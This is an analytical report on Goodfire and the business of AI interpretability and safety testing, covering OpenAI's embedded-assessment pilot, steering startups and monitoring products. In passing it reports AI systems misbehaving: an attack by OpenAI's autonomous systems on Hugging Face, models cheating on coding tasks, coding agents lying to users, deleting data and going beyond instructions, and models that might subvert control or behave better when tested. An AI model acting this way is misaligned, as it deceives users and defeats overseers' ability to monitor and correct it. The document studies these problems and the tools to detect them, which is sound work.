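Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part in the talks, which spanned several conversations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes the subject as "a possible acquisition or partnership" and reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire's Nick Cammarata.

Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it believed it could be more valuable if it stayed independent, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An independent Goodfire can sell to several AI developers, while OpenAI's competitors would be unlikely to open their models to an OpenAI subsidiary. "More valuable" could also mean more useful for safety, since more than one developer would benefit. This account comes from reporting on private talks, and the word "explored" leaves open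 whether OpenAI ever made a formal offer.

Goodfire's sales probably don't explain the price. Even at 25 times annual revenue, a $5 billion price would require revenue of $200 million a year, which is what 4,000 customers would pay if they used Ember at its cap day and night. OpenAI was more likely interested in the researchers and their methods. The timing suggests the breaches made both seem more urgent, but a company that trains models would want them for other reasons too. The agreement announced in November gives a better idea of what OpenAI wanted, because it describes actual work.

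### From a pledge to a pilot

That agreement is part of a programme of *embedded assessments*, in which outside researchers examine an AI company's models from inside the company. Pressure for such arrangements grew after details emerged about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Anthropic said it would set up such a programme, and Altman then promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that the principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

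OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Goodfire; Apollo Research, one of Ember's early users; METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Depending on the task, OpenAI may give them checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring records, and let them talk to the staff responsible.

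According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's work is mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire will analyse the models' internals with its own platform, presumably Silico. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on.

### How the four sets of terms compare

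| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Training runs and the internals of the models | Unclear | Findings from time to time |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Unclear | Unclear |
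| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | One report |

Apollo Research has the most precisely defined task, which is to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Any of these claims could be false, and readers of the final reports can check what Apollo concluded about each. Goodfire's task does not start from such a claim, because a debugging project succeeds if it finds and fixes some problems, whether or not the finished model is safe.

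METR's role falls somewhere between the two. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

The rules on publication are clearest for Apollo and Transluce. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

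Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although it will examine at least one. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce has editorial control over its report and can publicly list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has oversight of the company.

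METR accepted a comparable restriction in an earlier exercise with several AI developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose in the public version. METR's agreement with OpenAI may differ.

Goodfire's promise to publish is looser than Apollo's or Transluce's. It doesn't include a fixed set of questions, so readers can't tell what is missing. Goodfire could publish an interesting new probe, leave out a training run that went badly, and still fit OpenAI's description of the arrangement.

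OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually delay a person's move between jobs with conflicting interests. Transluce adds that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. This screening protects OpenAI's secrets but gives the public little assurance that an assessor is independent of OpenAI. Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because its shareholders might one day sell the company to OpenAI, which gives them a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

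### Who pays whom

Mowshowitz quotes no terms about a fee for Goodfire, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is paying the company. Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

OpenAI's general policy makes payment to Goodfire plausible. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both. It said that some decline and that payment never depends on the results. The rule against results-based payment prevents OpenAI from rewarding favorable findings directly, but an assessor that wants another contract may still hesitate to publish a damaging one.

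OpenAI published contract excerpts with the policy, and under them the terms of an assessment agreement are confidential. If Goodfire signed a similar agreement, it may need OpenAI's permission to disclose a fee. The excerpts come from agreements for testing models before release, so the embedded programme may have different rules.

Other auditors have tried to avoid the problem by refusing money. AVERI took no compensation for auditing Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using several companies' models. Brundage, who answered questions about the audit for AVERI, suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for auditing on a larger scale. A pool would make an auditor less dependent on the company it was examining, but it would suit Goodfire's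 project less well because other companies would have little reason to pay for debugging OpenAI's models.

### An assessor or a contractor

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He doesn't object to the work and is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. His description fits the known terms well. Goodfire brings its own product, works on problems in OpenAI's training runs and reports mainly to OpenAI's staff, which is similar to how most software consultants work.

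OpenAI nevertheless presents all four organisations as independent assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different standard, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo based many of its principles on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. By this standard, Goodfire's part of the programme is useful technical work, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

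Critics have also found the rest of the programme too restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation turns substantive. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

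OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if that is true, it doesn't meet Altman's September promise. Transluce, which agreed to the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

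Apollo's complaints became more specific after the announcement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described six people working on training, testing and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. A narrow scope is a serious problem for Apollo because a hidden tendency could show up in the parts of training it can't see. Goodfire could still do useful work on one part of one run, since a bug there is worth fixing even if others remain.

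Mowshowitz also criticises the access, but he credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing four credible organisations. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He is concerned that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described.

### The case for debugging in private

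Goodfire's work could still improve safety more than a public report would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only company staff are using it, for example by interfering with its successor's training. Preventing this requires finding the problem during training and telling someone who can change the run.

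Suppose Goodfire's probes show that, two weeks into a training run, a model has begun to cheat on its coding tasks. If Goodfire tells OpenAI's researchers that day, they can pause the run and repair the tasks. By the time a report came out four months later, the model would already have learned the habit, and its successor might have picked it up from training on its output. Goodfire proposed using probes this way in its research on reward hacking.

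Confidentiality may also make the work more thorough. Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models, which often matter most for this kind of risk. Goodfire can discuss these models with OpenAI's researchers because the researchers already have access to them. A company will probably also show more of its failures to someone trying to fix them than to someone who will write about them.

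Apollo's own principles partly support this argument. In them, Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings barely influence decisions about developing the most advanced models. Goodfire's findings go directly to people who work on those models.

If Goodfire found signs of deception shortly before a release, and removing the cause would take another month of training, OpenAI's researchers would know but might not have the authority to delay the release. Transluce can take disputes over its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, which also receives Transluce's complete findings. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role includes no equivalent commitment about who sees the findings. If OpenAI went ahead with the release, outsiders might never learn about the warning.

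Public reports can also influence people outside the company in a way that fixing a bug inside OpenAI would not. According to NPR, a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development raised concern among researchers, some of whom want new regulation.

OpenAI has already tried a method with some of the advantages of both. While preparing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it to help with biological or cyber attacks. According to OpenAI, outside experts spent several weeks reviewing these experiments, and it changed the final procedure on their recommendation. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. It could do the same with Goodfire by fixing problems immediately and later publishing a list of the findings and what it did about each.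 Some entries would need redacting, but readers would at least learn how often OpenAI had acted on a warning.

### Goodfire's position as a seller

Goodfire has a lot to gain from working with OpenAI, even if the fee is small. Most of its published experiments used open models, but at OpenAI it can test its tools on a leading company's training runs. A good result would persuade other developers much more than another demonstration on Gemma or Llama.

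OpenAI has more bargaining power than Goodfire. It chooses how much access to give, and it could end the pilot, build similar tools or try again to buy Goodfire. Goodfire had just over 40 employees in early 2026, so matching the six people Apollo planned to send would take about 15% of its workforce. Goodfire could replace a small customer fairly easily, but there are only a few companies like OpenAI.

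Silico's standard terms allow Goodfire to use records of such work to improve its platform, but the embedded agreement with OpenAI may not. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts allow assessors to use their own results for research and education, but not commercially, and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. If the embedded agreement has similar terms, Goodfire will find it harder to use what it learns at OpenAI to improve its product for other developers. That would weaken the commercial case for staying independent, which depends on selling to many developers.

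Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, is also an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI will want strong protection before letting Goodfire's staff examine unreleased models, even though a shareholding doesn't give Anthropic a right to a customer's secrets. Other developers may worry that Goodfire is getting too close to OpenAI. If the takeover had gone ahead, part of the purchase price could have gone to Anthropic.

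It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is buying safety work, better models, or both. OpenAI says the purpose is safety, and the breaches are good evidence that it had a safety problem, but the same work can also improve its models. In its February 2026 interview, Latent Space described post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, as Goodfire's first big market, with examples such as removing reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A coding agent that stops cheating on its tests is less likely to deceive its user and more likely to write code that works.

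This overlap between safety and performance helps Goodfire, because OpenAI can justify the project to people who care about either one. The contract is therefore good evidence of demand for safety assurance, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would pay for safety if it had to give up performance. A finding that led OpenAI to delay a release or accept a less capable model would be a clearer test.

The overlap also creates a practical problem for the other assessors, who shouldn't rely on Goodfire probes that OpenAI has used to guide training. Apollo may be able to find out which probes OpenAI used, because its first stage includes access to records of training interventions. It could then test the model with different probes.

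## Other firms selling steering or safety testing

Goodfire sold feature steering to the public for about fourteen months before it moved to model training. Several smaller startups have also offered control over a model's internals, but none is known to have built a lasting business on editing the features of models that customers already use. Organisations that test or monitor AI from the outside have found customers more easily, though one of them has since sold itself to a software company.

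### Tilde and the unwanted regexes

In December 2024, the month Ember launched, the startup Tilde Research published a case study called Sieve. Another startup, Benchify, wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any break it. Benchify wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, but the model kept using them. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, and had given up on both. Marks thought that, if the result held up, this was the first known use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a problem someone had run into in practice.

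For *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a billion tokens of Python code and instructions about code. Training took about nine hours on an A100, a common AI chip, which would cost a few tens of dollars at most to rent for that long. A customer with one well-defined problem could therefore afford its own SAE instead of paying for a general catalogue of features like Ember's.

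The features both detected regexes and steered the model away from them. The simplest edit of this kind is

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i & \text{if } f_i(x) > \tau \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the activity and direction of a regex feature, $c$ is the strength to hold it at, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is 2 and $c$ is 0. On a token where the regex feature has an activity of 6, the edit removes all of it. On a token where the activity is 0.5, nothing happens. Most of the code never triggers the edit, so the model should avoid much of the general damage that O'Brien and colleagues found when they steered on every token.

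Tilde Research's *Sieve*, the project's code page, reports "Pareto dominance" for the SAE methods, meaning that they gave a better trade-off than the competing methods at every steering strength. Stronger steering removes more regexes but usually does more harm to the rest of the code. The competing methods included classifiers and steering directions that the researchers obtained by training probes on datasets they had assembled.

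AxBench found nearly the opposite a month later: SAE features did much worse than simpler methods at both detection and steering. Both results could be right, because Tilde trained its SAEs on the kind of text the customer needed and targeted one behaviour, while AxBench used general SAEs and 500 concepts with automatic labels. An SAE also beat ordinary probes in Rakuten's filter for personal data, where the probes had again been trained on examples that differed from the real messages.

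How Sieve compares with a good prompt or filter is less clear. The prompts Benchify tried didn't work well enough, but a more determined effort might have succeeded. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, suggested a simpler alternative. Software could check the last hundred or so tokens for a regex, delete them if it found one, insert a comment telling the model not to use regexes, and let the model continue. Ordinary software can spot most regexes in Python because the code has to call a library to use them. This method would waste only about a hundred tokens per correction and wouldn't require training an SAE or reading the model's activity.

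Benchify did not put Sieve into production because it was focusing on parts of its product unrelated to machine learning. Tilde released the SAEs under a licence that allows commercial use. Unlike most steering demonstrations, Sieve both addressed a real customer problem and produced a promising result, but there is no known sale.

### Wisent and Reticular

Wisent makes software that compares a model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting answers, such as a truthful one and a hallucinated one, and uses the difference to recognise similar behaviour later. The difference can also serve as a steering direction, as in the difference-in-means method, which scored well below prompting in AxBench.

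Wisent's launch listing, on Product Hunt's *Wisent* page, had the slogan "AI. Now with Personality" and offered to make a model safe, free of hallucinations, happy or depressed. The software treats all of these as the same kind of setting, so Wisent was pitching customisation and safety to anyone who wanted either. Wisent's open-source version is aimed more narrowly at harmful outputs and hallucinations. Both versions are free, and customers can run the open-source one on their own machines. Goodfire had a similar problem after it released Ember's SAEs. Wisent could still charge for support or hosting, but it has no known paying customers.

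Reticular, founded in 2024, tried to sell steering to drug companies. Its launch post offered direct control over AI models of proteins to "design partners", early users who help shape a product. In its demonstration, Reticular steered a model towards versions of green fluorescent protein that would glow more brightly. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed Reticular, publishes the sales argument that better control would save drug companies millions in wasted experiments.

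Reticular's research was more detailed than its sales material. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied ESM2-3B, a model of protein sequences that another model, ESMFold, uses to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. It used Matryoshka SAEs, which have to rebuild the model's activity several times, each time with a larger set of features:

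$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. If $m$ takes the values 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the first hundred features must give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, so they tend to capture broad patterns while the rest capture details. This suits proteins, where small local shapes combine into larger ones. The Matryoshka SAEs preserved the model's predictions at least as well as two standard kinds of SAE, and steering their features changed properties of the structures that ESMFold predicted. A drug company would still need laboratory tests to check whether the real protein had changed in the same way.

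Steering a protein model, like steering Evo 2, doesn't have to compete with a written prompt, but Reticular has left this market. Y Combinator's *Reticular* page now describes the company as "Scaling Genomic AI for Embryo Selection", which means using DNA predictions to choose between embryos, and lists a team of two. Startups this small change direction for many reasons, so the change is only weak evidence that drug companies didn't want steering. A buyer choosing between embryos would pay for an accurate prediction, whether or not interpretability helped produce it.

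### Guide Labs builds its own model

Guide Labs agrees with many of the criticisms of feature steering and attributes the problems to the models themselves. Its *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that SAEs and probes look for controllable concepts in models that may never have had them. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and the effects of two edits may not add up when they are made together. Guide Labs' remedy is to train a model in which every prediction has to pass through concepts people can understand.

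In a simple version of this design, the score of each possible next word $w$ is a sum over concepts:

$$s_w = \sum_k c_k\, a_{k,w}$$

where $c_k$ is the activity of concept $k$ and $a_{k,w}$ is how strongly that concept favours the word. Suppose "fuse" has a score of 5, with 4 points from an explosives concept and 1 from an electronics concept. Setting the explosives concept to zero lowers the score to 1, and an electrician can still get the word. An SAE edit is less predictable because its effects pass through all the later layers. The design still depends on good concepts, since dangerous instructions could also draw on ordinary chemistry.

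Guide Labs released a language model that users can steer in February 2026, the month Goodfire announced the end of its steering interface. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can trace any word the model generates to concepts and training data, and can turn concepts up or down without retraining. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

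Guide Labs presents this control partly as a safety product. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes an audit that finds the concepts behind a harmful answer and then a fix that suppresses them. In one example, the fix steers the model away from giving instructions for explosives. A buyer would also want to know how often the same edit makes harmless answers worse, since that was the main drawback of steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini.

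Guide Labs' approach is difficult to sell because customers have to switch to its model, which has only about 8 billion weights. Larger versions may be feasible, since Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as training compute increased a thousandfold. But training a competitor to the leading models would cost far more than the company's $9 million seed round, which Initialized Capital led (Classmethod, *Can You See What's Inside?*). In June, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announced a platform built on the model, but it was an invitation-only research preview and the company was still looking for partners. Guide Labs therefore remains committed to steering, but it is at an earlier commercial stage than Goodfire was with Ember.

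### CTGT's customers

The evidence that CTGT has customers is stronger than for these firms, but the evidence that it sells feature steering is much weaker. Gradient, the venture firm that led its seed round, says the founders had done interpretability-inspired research at UC San Diego. It describes the product as a toolkit for customising, training and deploying models, and says CTGT had already won business customers. Gradient puts the round at $7.2 million, while CTGT's Y Combinator directory entry lists $8 million.

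CTGT says it works with Fortune 500 companies, including large financial institutions, and that its software prevents 96.5% of hallucinations and makes models up to 3.3 times as accurate on specialised tasks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a 3.3-fold gain is possible only where the original model was right about 30% of the time or less. The gain may be real and valuable on a hard task, but it is a best case. CTGT advertises results, self-hosting and lower costs, and says little about model features. Its customers appear to be buying better capabilities, much like the companies Goodfire now markets Silico to.

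### Haize Labs and the sale to Beacon

Haize Labs once used Ember for red-teaming, but it normally tests AI systems without examining the model's internal activity. Haize Labs (2025) advertised four products: one graded a system's answers by the customer's own standards, one searched for inputs that made the system fail, one monitored it in use, and one improved it. The first two need only the system's inputs and outputs. The company also promised on its site to let customers observe the "inner workings" of their system, which most likely meant the steps an application takes, since businesses can't see the internal activity of most commercial models.

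*Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026) lists Air Canada, Anthropic, Deloitte, Epic Games and OpenAI as Haize Labs customers. Haize Labs also worked with the model developer AI21 Labs, running automated attacks on the Jamba model to test whether it followed a code of conduct for business. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company did red-teaming with the leading AI developers, sold an evaluation and monitoring platform to large businesses, and helped small businesses for free. Its known funding is a $12.5 million seed round from General Catalyst in August 2024, according to Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a job-site profile and not a strong source.

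On 17 September 2026, the Canadian company Beacon Software announced that it had bought Haize Labs. Beacon owns 45 software companies that serve customers such as campgrounds and construction firms, and it wants to add AI to their products. Haize's team will become Beacon's applied research group, led by Haize's chief executive, Leonard Tang. Beacon didn't disclose the price, so it is unclear whether the sale was a success for Haize or a rescue. Haize had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but will now mainly work on making business software reliable. Scott reports that work for family restaurants and immigration law firms was part of the deal's appeal.

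### Apollo Research and Watcher

Apollo Research has moved towards selling a product too. In May 2024, it was doing fundamental interpretability research, had a contract with the UK's AI Safety Institute to develop tests for deception, and was starting to explore tests that use a model's internals. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the legal form Goodfire has, and had raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y to build products (Apollo Research, 2026). Philanthropy still partly funds its governance work and some of its research. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved some board seats for independent directors.

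The product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for a user. Apollo Research introduced Watcher in *Apollo x Tailscale* (February 2026), where it reported seeing coding agents lie to users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. Watcher works in two stages.

1. Before an agent acts, Watcher compares the action with what the user asked for and gives it a risk score. If the agent tries to change a live database without being asked, Watcher can block the change and give a reason.
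2. It also reviews whole sessions for problems such as data sent to the wrong place, and reports them to the customer's security team.

Watcher uses language models to do the grading, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher* documentation. They read the record of what the agent did, so Watcher needs no access to the agent's internal activity. Apollo can therefore sell it to companies that use Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, whose underlying models Ember could never have steered. Customers can also run Watcher entirely on their own machines, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*.

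Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* says the monitor catches 93% of high-severity failures and flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, while adding 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. A company that spends $10,000 a month on agents would pay $300 to $500 more. An agent that took 1,000 harmless actions could still trigger nearly ten false alarms, which matters if each one interrupts an engineer.

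By late 2026, Apollo Research said Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month for fast-growing startups and multinational companies. It would have taken more than 900 customers running at Ember's standard cap around the clock to use two trillion tokens in a month. Apollo offers a free version as well as one for large businesses, so its income can't be estimated from the traffic. But the traffic shows that companies use this kind of monitoring on a scale that Ember's public terms could hardly have supported.

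### Transluce and the non-profit model

Transluce gives most of its tools away. In a funding appeal from around the end of 2025, it set a target of $11 million for the year and said earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It hoped to turn that revenue into a sustainable business, with donations paying for public-interest work that customers might not support. Transluce is also a contractor to the EU AI Office, so some of its demand comes from government.

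Transluce's main product, Docent, reads records of what AI agents did and explains why they failed. More than 25 organisations had used it by the time of the appeal, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo and the investment firm Bridgewater. Transluce didn't say how many paid.

Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* recommends Docent for improving an agent's prompts and instructions, comparing versions of a model during training, and finding faults in tests. Anthropic used it in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before release, and a separate case study used it to find out why one version of OpenAI's Codex did worse than another on a coding test. Outside testing therefore mixes safety assurance (Claude 4) with capability improvement (Codex), much as Goodfire's work does.

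Transluce studies model internals. It has released software that describes individual neurons in plain language, with more than 12,000 downloads, and has trained models to explain their own internal activity. But Docent does not rely on this work. In its unpaid pilot at OpenAI, Transluce can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. This is more than most outside testers see, but it is text rather than internal activity.

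### Why buyers choose tests and monitors

| Organisation | Main offer | Needs model internals? | Evidence of demand | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | Steering away from regexes | Yes | One company's problem; no deployment | Free code and SAEs |
| Wisent | Control from contrasting pairs | Yes | No known buyer | Free software |
| Reticular | Steering protein models | Yes | Unnamed design partners | Now in embryo selection |
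| Guide Labs | A model with built-in concepts | Yes, in its own model | Seeking partners | Invitation-only preview |
| CTGT | Customised business models | Unclear | Unnamed large companies | Selling to businesses |
| Haize Labs | Red-teaming and monitoring | Usually no | Several named companies | Part of Beacon |
| Apollo Research | Monitoring coding agents | No | Trillions of tokens a month | Free and paid versions |
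| Transluce | Analysis of agents' records | No | More than 25 users | Non-profit with some revenue |

Goodfire's change of product was fairly typical of firms that sold control over existing models, but it was unusual in raising $150 million afterwards. Guide Labs and CTGT each raised less than a tenth of that in their seed rounds, so they had far less time to look for a better use of the same research.

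The testers' advantage comes largely from working with text and actions. They can test closed models and rerun the same tests when a customer switches models, whereas a seller of SAE steering usually has to start over. The benefit is also easy to see, because a head of security can understand a log entry for a blocked deletion without knowing what an SAE feature is.

Larger security companies have found the same demand. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) reported in September that HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, with over 50 new customers. HiddenLayer scans models for tampering, attacks them to find weaknesses and monitors them in use. Gray Swan, which raised $40 million, sells an automated red-teaming agent and trains its products on more than a million attacks from a public competition.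 Its customers include leading AI developers. None of this work requires knowing which features a model contains, though some of it requires a copy of the model's files.

Companies have bought safety assurance mainly as behavioural tests and monitoring. Most of these products protect them from leaks, deleted data and embarrassing answers. Detecting a model that deliberately hides its aims is harder. Apollo itself argues that evaluators need deeper access to model internals, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In September 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

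## What the sources of money imply for research

The safety products that sell best mostly protect the company that buys them. A business that pays Apollo to stop a coding agent from deleting its database gets nearly all the benefit. If a model deceived its developer and did serious damage elsewhere, most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought a safety product. Critics of commercial safety work therefore expect firms like Goodfire to shift towards research that improves products, whatever their founders intend.

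### Why research might drift

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A firm mostly researches what its buyers pay for.
2. Buyers mostly pay for performance they can measure.
3. Much of the benefit of safety assurance goes to people who are not customers.
4. The firm's research will therefore drift towards capabilities.

*Should you start a for profit AI safety org*, a career adviser's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that customers distort research much more than donors do. According to the post, customers usually want a purchase to make their own lives better and don't care whether it improves the world, while donors usually want to improve the world as well.

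Some arithmetic shows why a sensible buyer might turn down a worthwhile safety inspection. Let $B$ be the expected harm that the inspection prevents, $s$ the share of that harm the buyer would have suffered, and $c$ the price. The buyer gains from the inspection only if

$$sB > c$$

Suppose the inspection costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 10%. The developer would be spending $1 million to save $500,000, so it declines, even though society as a whole would be $4 million better off. If a liability law raised the developer's share to 40%, the inspection would save it $2 million, and it would buy. The buyer of a capability improvement gets most of the gain without such a law.

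Anyone who could see a firm's contracts and staff time could test whether its research follows its sales and whether its buyers insist on measurable performance. Most of Goodfire's known deals fit the premise about buyers fairly well, though OpenAI's security breaches seem to have created real demand for safety work. The premise about who benefits is much harder to test for the worst harms, because they haven't happened. It is weakest for ordinary harms such as data leaks, where fines and lost business already give the customer a strong reason to pay. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that no regulator, insurer or donor will pay for what customers won't.

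### Ho's case for selling safety

Before founding Goodfire, Eric Ho wrote in *Some for profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023) that venture capital could let a company grow far more quickly than donations would, and that companies would attract people who might not join a non-profit. Ho guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance. At 5%, firms that sell safety would take in $5 billion of every $100 billion spent on AI.

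Interpretability software was one of eleven business ideas in the post. Ho expected a firm to give the software away and charge large companies for security, support and services, and thought regulation might eventually require such tools. The list also included red-teaming, testing and monitoring, which have since been easier to sell than steering.

Ho saw the incentive problem and recommended that, as far as possible, a company earn its money in a way that serves its mission. One of the eleven ideas was to build a useful product while doing safety research. Ho warned that this works only if the product's success depends on the research. Ho also doubted that anyone could do much for safety without making models more capable or easier to deploy, and thought advancing both safety and capabilities was better than advancing capabilities alone.

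Goodfire's work supports the idea that one method can serve both product development and safety. Its probes for cheating, for example, could interest teams working on either. But someone still has to choose which behaviour to look for, and the two uses can conflict, because training a model against a probe may make the probe less reliable as a safety check.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied to the post with two ways a well-meant company could go wrong. A company that sells a product to subsidise safety research might move its best people to the product, because it needs the product to survive. A company that wants to test the most advanced models might find few buyers, while many businesses with ordinary models would pay well for tests of their own applications. Hobbhahn feared that founders would easily justify each step, and that investors and staff who had joined for the product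 would make it hard to turn back. Ho agreed that the choice of business model was critical. Apollo now sells Watcher to ordinary businesses, so it faces similar pressure.

In perhaps the best reply to Hobbhahn, another commenter argued that research would go better without any need for profit, but only if someone else paid for it, and safety research was short of money. The alternative to a research programme somewhat distorted by the need for profit may be doing alignment work in the evenings after a day job.

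Ho predicted that startups that began with short-term safety problems would be well placed to tackle long-term ones. Goodfire's record partly supports this prediction. Goodfire was selling tone control in December 2024, and less than two years later it had an agreement to examine OpenAI's training runs. But it got there mainly through investors' money, scientific collaborations and work on model performance, and short-term safety sales played a small part.

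### What investors bought

Goodfire's largest known income is from investors, who put in $207 million over three rounds.

| Round | Amount and valuation | Promises about performance and knowledge | Promises about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million; no valuation announced | Easier debugging, precise control, less retraining and trial-and-error prompting | Safer, more reliable AI and lower catastrophic risk |
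| April 2025 | $50 million, reportedly at $200 million | Better performance, control of behaviour, new knowledge from models | A basis for safe and powerful future models |
| February 2026 | $150 million at $1.25 billion | Better ways to design and train models; scientific discovery | Monitoring, transparency and alignment |

The first announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), was aimed mainly at businesses. It cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. It mentioned catastrophic risk once, in the company description at the end. Most of the specific promises in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025) were about what users could do with Ember, though Ho also warned that nobody understood how models fail.

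By February 2026, Goodfire had built its platform around two main uses, model design and scientific discovery. It discussed alignment separately and described its mission as being able to fix models and specify their behaviour. It did not mention catastrophic risk in either of the later announcements, but it wrote much more about alignment in 2026 than in 2024, so the omission is poor evidence that the company had lost interest in safety.

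The investors had mixed motives too. The venture firm DFJ Growth explained its investment in a post titled *Goodfire*, describing the company's technology as a control layer that would let developers improve models faster and help businesses adopt AI for important work. The firm praised Goodfire's "highly targeted and efficient model tuning in financial services", and also wrote that humanity can't control what it doesn't understand. An investor can believe in both the technology's commercial value and the need to understand AI, but expects a return mainly from the commercial value.

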